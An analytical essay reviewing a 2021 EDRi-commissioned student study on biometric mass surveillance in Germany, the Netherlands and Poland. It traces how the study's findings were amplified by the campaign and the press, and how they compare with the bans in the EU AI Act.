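In shops and stadiums, the students again describe actual facial recognition. A Jumbo supermarket in Alphen aan den Rijn scanned customers at the entrance to pick out people with shopping bans or a record of shoplifting. After press coverage and questions in parliament, the owner switched the system off in December 2019. When he proposed to turn it on again a year later, the data protection authority issued a formal warning that preventing shoplifting didn't justify it. This finding holds up because the shop scanned everyone who came in and the regulator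 agreed with the students about the law.

They are less careful in grouping the private uses together. Their list includes e-gates at Schiphol airport, a turnstile at the football club Heracles, and a trial in which a Rotterdam transport company tried to recognise 57 banned passengers in a city of about 620,000. The Rotterdam trial raises a real question of proportionality, but it is unclear why the Heracles turnstile is on the list, since fans can choose whether to use it and their pictures are stored only on their own phones.

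### The living labs

"Living labs" are city areas where Dutch police, councils and companies test surveillance technology on whoever is there. Reclaim Your Face's *Biometric mass surveillance in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland* names Roermond, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Enschede as cities with such projects.

In Roermond, the police were looking for travelling gangs of shoplifters, which in practice meant people they took to be Eastern European. Sensors recorded a car's number plate, model and route to a shopping centre, and an algorithm turned these into a risk score. A high score alerted officers, who could stop the car under ordinary traffic law without giving the real reason. When Amnesty International asked for evidence that this worked, the police couldn't provide any. They also hadn't assessed the privacy risks beforehand.

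The Roermond project is disturbing, arguably worse than some of the facial recognition in the report. But number plates aren't biometric data, and the students describe the material only as personal data in their legal analysis, so a ban on biometric surveillance wouldn't cover it.

The Eindhoven lab, on a street of bars called Stratumseind, is harder to classify. It combined cameras, sound meters and social media analysis with 22 lamp posts whose colour was meant to influence the crowd's mood. One project, CityPulse, showed people as moving dots on a map and looked for patterns that might mean a fight, checking them against the volume and pitch of voices. If it predicted trouble, it notified the police control room.

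CityPulse shows people as unnamed dots, so its data probably falls outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data unless the operators could trace the dots back to individuals. The students nevertheless describe the lab's data as including biometric data. They could have objected to a city analysing people's voices for signs of aggression without deciding whether the data is biometric, and that would have been clearer.

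### Fingerprints on identity cards

The report criticises Germany and Poland over fingerprints on identity cards, which a 2019 EU regulation required. Germany made two index fingerprints compulsory from August 2021, while Poland still had only a bill. The students argue that Germans can't meaningfully consent because identity cards are mandatory. Here they do acknowledge that Schwarz lost his passport case, but they argue that it differs because a passport is for travel, while identity cards affect every citizen.

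The students also fear that the police and foreign governments could gain access to the data. The comparison with surveillance fails here, because the prints are stored on a chip in the holder's own card. The regulation provides for no central database and requires the issuing authority to delete its copy within 90 days of issue. The 2017 German law that the students cite gave the police automated access to photographs from identity documents, not to fingerprints. So officers can't identify someone by matching a print from a protest banner against the nation's identity cards.

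The EU Court of Justice decided the question in March 2024, in case C-61/22, after a German asked the city of Wiesbaden for an identity card without fingerprints. It held that the requirement limited the rights to private life and data protection but that, contrary to what the students had argued, preventing forgery and identity theft justified it. The Court still declared the regulation invalid because the EU had adopted it by the wrong legislative procedure. To avoid disruption, it kept the rules in force until the end of 2026 at the latest. In June 2025 the Council adopted a replacement that again requires fingerprints.

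### Poland's quarantine app and Pegasus

From April 2020 most Poles in home quarantine had to install an app that prompted them to take a selfie at unpredictable times, with 20 minutes to respond. The app compared the selfie with a reference photo and checked the phone's location. People who didn't respond could expect a visit from the police.

The quarantine app was biometric and compulsory, and covered a great many people. But it confirmed that a known person was at a known address, much like an electronic tag, and didn't identify strangers in public, so it is a poor fit for EDRi's own definition of biometric mass surveillance. EDRi adds in the foreword that police kept visiting people after their quarantine had ended. If so, they were using data they should have stopped using, which is a good reason for strict deletion rules. But it is little evidence about facial recognition, since officers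 need only an address to make such a visit.

Pegasus fits even less well, because it doesn't depend on biometric data. The spyware, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets an agency read the messages on a phone, copy its files and turn on its microphone.

However, the report's use of Pegasus as a warning about the Polish agencies looks more justified now than it did in 2021. Later that year, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus against a Polish opposition senator, a lawyer and a prosecutor. In April 2024, after a change of government, the Polish prosecutor general reported that the agencies had targeted 578 people with it between 2017 and 2022.

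The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Poland's surveillance laws a month later, in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*. Two of the five applicants worked for Fundacja Panoptykon, which had helped EDRi with the report. The Court found that Poland had violated the right to private life through its rules on secret surveillance by the police and intelligence services, its general retention of communications data, and the surveillance powers in its anti-terrorism law. People had no effective way to find out about such surveillance or challenge it. The judgment strongly supports the students' doubts about oversight in Poland, but it concerned communications rather than faces or fingerprints.

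## Which gaps in the law did it name, and what part did it play in the AI Act debate?

The students (Montag and colleagues) and EDRi mostly criticise the same gaps, but EDRi tends to add a motive, and only EDRi asks for a ban. The students come closest to a recommendation at the end of the Polish chapter, where they suggest that Poland could strengthen its own rules on biometric data, which would regulate the technology rather than prohibit it. In their General Summary, they conclude that the practices fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. They also criticise "trials" and slow authorities there, but make no recommendations.

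### The gaps

The students' analysis and EDRi's foreword both criticise broad exceptions. The students' most specific German example is the federal rule on video surveillance, which permits filming for "legitimate interests", a ground they call open-ended. But this rule concerns ordinary video, and they read the same statute as setting "a very high bar" once public authorities process biometric data. German law therefore allows cameras on loose grounds but strictly limits their use for face recognition, so someone has to notice when the police move from ordinary filming to recognising faces. EDRi's foreword makes the broader claim that loopholes and grey areas permit biometric mass surveillance in practice.

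The students found a clearer gap in Poland. The Polish law implementing the Law Enforcement Directive doesn't apply to the statutory tasks of four security agencies, including the anti-corruption bureau, which they suspected of buying Pegasus. In 2014 the Constitutional Tribunal recommended an independent body to oversee surveillance, but parliament never created one. Since 2016, Polish courts have been unable to exclude evidence solely because it was obtained illegally, with a few exceptions, such as evidence that an official obtained through murder. An EU ban on biometric surveillance would not close any of these serious gaps.

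EDRi accuses organisations of deliberately misusing consent as a legal basis. The students' newest example is HooYu, a British company whose age checks a German youth protection commission approved in January 2021. Users photograph themselves and an identity document before entering a site, such as one for gambling. The students call the choice illusory because the only alternative is to stay away. This stretches the *Schwarz* passport ruling a long way, since people can live without online gambling. The students argue more convincingly that "seamless" services, as biometrics companies like to market them, give customers no chance to refuse because customers never have to stop and do anything.

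The students and EDRi differ most clearly in tone when they discuss trials. The students write that several projects "appear to have evaded closer scrutiny" because they were temporary, while EDRi calls the "trial" label a cynical attempt to avoid regulators. The evidence supports the students' wording. They found press reports of Dutch police trying out a smartphone app, body cameras and software for recognising people in videos of crowds, but could rarely find out the legal basis or the end date. This shows that the police were secretive, but not why. Calling a project a trial also doesn't change the law that applies to it. The students cite a decision by the Swedish data protection authority that a small facial recognition trial in a school was illegal.

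EDRi also blames a lack of money and staff at the data protection authorities. The students agree about the Netherlands, and for Germany they cite Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, who said the country lacked oversight bodies able to "knock on the doors" of state agencies. Their Hamburg cases only partly support this explanation. The authority there took almost a year over Clearview AI and then dealt with only one man's data, and more staff might have helped. It also ordered the deletion of the G20 face database, but the court held that it lacked the power to do so, a problem more funding would not have solved.

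The students and EDRi agree that too much of the enforcement falls to private citizens, and the cases support this. A Hamburg resident and the privacy group noyb helped advance the Clearview case, and the order against filming Breslauer Platz in Cologne followed an individual's lawsuit. People can't challenge a system if they don't know it exists.

Another gap concerns private cameras in the Netherlands. A Dutch mayor needs authority from the elected council to put city cameras in the street to keep order, but the police can get footage of the same street from a shopkeeper without any such decision. EDRi calls the police's efforts to obtain this footage "a brazen attempt to circumvent the rules", and the gap is real, since no council ever voted on the cameras in the police register. But the Reclaim Your Face campaign goes too far when it claims, on its page about the study, *NEW REPORT*,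 that the usual laws on police use of biometric data "no longer apply", because the Police Data Act and the Directive still apply once detectives have the footage.

### If it is already illegal, why ban it?

Most of these gaps are failures to apply existing law. This is a problem for EDRi, because if the practices are already unlawful, a second law against them might change nothing.

In its introduction to the German chapter, EDRi argues that existing prohibitions "have not translated into a real ban". It gives the example of Cologne, where the court stepped in only after the police had put up the cameras. EDRi wants a law that would stop anyone from deploying such systems in the first place.

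Taken literally, this argument isn't convincing, because a ban also has to be enforced. A police force that misreads "strictly necessary" can also misread a prohibition, and somebody would still have to find out and complain. Regulators can also sometimes act early under existing law. The Dutch authority warned the Jumbo supermarket before the owner switched his cameras back on.

The gaps in the law provide a better argument for a ban. Under a necessity test, an authority with few staff has to argue each case against a police force that knows far more about its own investigations. A judge may then accept "tactically sensible" as good enough, as happened in Hamburg. Under a ban, the authority only has to show that the system was running, but the ban also forbids uses that would have passed the test.

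EDRi writes in the foreword that the European Commission thought current rules sufficient, but by July 2021 this was only partly true. The Commission's April proposal for the AI Act would have prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public, with exceptions for finding victims such as missing children, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects of listed crimes. For companies and councils, the Commission relied on existing data protection law, reasoning that the GDPR already forbids most such processing. For police searches of recorded footage, it proposed technical requirements but no ban. EDRi and the Commission therefore disagreed about the exceptions and about all uses other than live use by police.

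Member state governments wanted to give the police more leeway. In December 2022 they agreed a Council position that kept the prohibition but added threats to critical infrastructure to the exceptions and excluded national security from the Act. They argued that police should be able to use the technology in exceptional situations where it is strictly necessary. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, however, had called for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

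To find a kidnapped child, facial recognition software has to measure every face in the crowd. Even a narrow exception for such searches therefore needs cameras that can scan everybody, which is what worried the students about "biometric-ready" cameras. Still, it is hard to tell the child's parents that the police may not use a tool that could find her.

### How EDRi and Jakubowska used the report

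Jakubowska signed the launch text, as a mailing-list copy shows (Jakubowska, in *New EDRi report reveals depths of biometric mass surveillance*). In the version on EDRi's website, *Booklet*, she appeals to the presumption of innocence, warning that each of us "is treated as suspicious until 'proven' innocent". She also calls the AI Act a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for a ban and asks readers to sign the citizens' initiative.

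In a second version for the press, EDRi's *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021), she objects to discriminatory "systems and databases", while the website version has only "systems". Including "databases" helps because the Dutch databases are among the best-documented parts of the study.

The claims about Cologne grew stronger between the study and the campaign. The students write that the cameras "are capable of live facial recognition". EDRi's introduction to their chapter is similar, saying that "so-called 'biometric ready' cameras have been installed". The launch page and the press version both say that the authorities "have deployed facial recognition systems" outside LGBTQ+ venues, religious venues, surgeries and lawyers' offices. Reclaim Your Face first says, more cautiously, that people "may have had their faces illegally captured", but further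 down it also states the deployment as fact.

EDRi similarly turned the Dutch free camera checks and subsidised doorbells into an allegation that police used "financial incentives" to get footage, and Reclaim Your Face alleged that they "paid people to share" it. A free check that automatically registers the camera is a nudge, perhaps a sly one, but it isn't payment for footage.

The press version quotes Lotte Houwing of Bits of Freedom, EDRi's Dutch member, as saying that one in twelve people in the Netherlands is in the police face database, "often without any justification". The one-in-twelve figure is right. As for "often", the figures the students cite suggest that roughly one in eight people in the database might be eligible for removal.

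EDRi could have avoided this by leading with Hamburg and the Dutch database of foreign nationals, where the evidence was much stronger.

### The press and Parliament

Journalists had little chance of telling EDRi's words from the students'. The German "overall summary" that EDRi offered for download consists of EDRi's own foreword and introduction to the German chapter. It leaves out the students' General Summary and includes only two short quotations from their work.

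Biometric Update published one of the longer accounts, and it is more careful about Cologne than EDRi, saying only that police bought and installed "biometric ready" equipment. But it presents EDRi's opinions as the study's findings, and it applies EDRi's "brazen attempt" remark, which was about doorbell footage, to the living labs. It also says the researchers "predict" open-ended use of biometric mass surveillance, but the student researchers were describing what they thought was already happening.

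The Dutch trade site Computable attributes EDRi's description of the living labs as particularly chilling to the researchers. It adds that a data protection impact assessment was mandatory, which wasn't yet true when the police introduced CATCH. *Biometrics like in China*, a blog post by Lost in EU, credits the study to experts from EDRi and the Chaos Computer Club and omits the students. It also says live facial recognition "repeatedly" targeted religious and LGBT groups, adding "repeatedly" to a claim that was already wrong in the foreword. EUbusiness' *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021) reprinted the press text.

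The coverage was modest, mostly in specialist outlets and mostly in EDRi's words. It shows that the launch reached people who follow the subject, but not that any lawmaker changed a vote or drafted an amendment because of the study.

On 6 October 2021 the European Parliament called for a ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. Its civil liberties committee had approved the text on 29 June, eight days before EDRi's report came out, so the timing doesn't show that the report influenced the Parliament's position. The EU's two data protection bodies had also called for a ban earlier in June, and The Independent wrote in July that campaigners, computing experts and "even the pope" wanted a moratorium. With so many people asking for much the same thing, it is very hard to isolate what one study contributed.

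The Reclaim Your Face campaign listed four members of the European Parliament as supporters, including Patrick Breyer of the Greens/EFA group. If the students' work reached the negotiations, it most likely did so through them, but their support for the campaign doesn't show that they used its evidence.

The citizens' initiative failed as a formal instrument. When collection closed in 2022, it was still far short of the million signatures it needed.

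### What the AI Act bans

In June 2023 the Parliament came close to what EDRi wanted. It voted to ban everyone, including companies, from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, and to allow searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. It gave up much of this in the deal it negotiated with member state governments in December 2023.

The final Act prohibits police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions:

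- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in 16 types of serious crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Each country decides whether to allow the exceptions. To do so, it must first pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in urgent cases they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

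The most reported offences in central Cologne included pickpocketing, robbery and drug crime, according to figures the police gave the court. The students doubted that these were serious enough to justify biometric surveillance. Under the Act, police could use live recognition to look for an armed robber or a drug trafficker, if German law allowed it, but not for a pickpocket.

The rules on recorded footage are much weaker. Police may not search it in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. When they look for a particular suspect, they need approval within 48 hours. But they don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Dutch detectives normally use CATCH, the system the students examined most closely, for this purpose, so their usual searches don't need a judge's approval under the Act.

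The distinction between live and recorded footage also matters because the rules for recorded footage are weaker. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission explains that a search no longer counts as live at least when the person has probably left the place. A police force that runs the day's station footage through the software in the evening therefore falls under the weaker rules, even though it scans as many faces as a live search would.

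EDRi did best on scraping. The Act bans AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, with no exception for the police. Clearview's business fits that description. The ban might also cover the Hamburg G20 database, though the police could argue that they had gathered footage of particular riots to investigate particular crimes.

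Other cases in the study fall outside these bans:

- **Supermarkets.** The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so a shop like Jumbo is still a matter for the GDPR.
- **The street in Eindhoven.** The Act prohibits reading people's emotions at work and in education, but not in a street full of bars.
- **Intelligence agencies.** National security is outside the Act, so it wouldn't have helped with the Polish agencies.
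- **Camera makers.** The ban covers using live identification, not selling it. The students had objected to companies designing cameras for biometric surveillance whether or not it was legal where they sold them.

The AI Act addressed one gap that the study identified. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the rules still apply to a street deployment that is called a trial.

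Writing about the December 2023 deal, EDRi said the Act "has not lived up to its potential". Jakubowska was harsher, saying it was hard to be excited about a law that had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public, and calling the package on biometrics "at best lukewarm". "Legalise" is arguable, because the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use the technology, and EU law had no specific ban before. But she was right that the Act sets out which uses governments may permit, and a government that wants live recognition can now cite that list.

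Jakubowska and her allies continued their work in 2024. She co-edited a book on biometrics with members of the SHARE Foundation, which had campaigned against the cameras in Belgrade (Jakubowska, Petrovski and Krivokapić (2024), in *Beyond the Face*). That autumn ECNL (2024), a legal organisation for civil society that had backed Reclaim Your Face, collected tactics for groups that don't normally work on digital rights.

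### After the Act

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including approval for searches of recorded footage, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Germany has moved towards more facial recognition. In July 2025, police in the state of Hesse openly began using it live in the area around Frankfurt's main station, under a state law amended the previous December. They look for missing people and people they consider a terrorist threat, among others. EDRi had wrongly reported such use in Cologne in 2021.

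The federal government wants to go further with recorded images. The 2025 coalition agreement promised to let security authorities compare faces with publicly available pictures online. According to Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in alarming its readers, the justice ministry has drafted a law to let police do this with footage of crimes.

Experts cited by the company think the software can't search for a suspect's face without first building a database of the faces on the public internet to compare it with. The Act bans building such a database, which is a problem for the ministry even though it could argue that looking for one suspect is targeted and therefore allowed. AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind Reclaim Your Face, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, want the draft withdrawn because they don't believe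 amendments can fix it.
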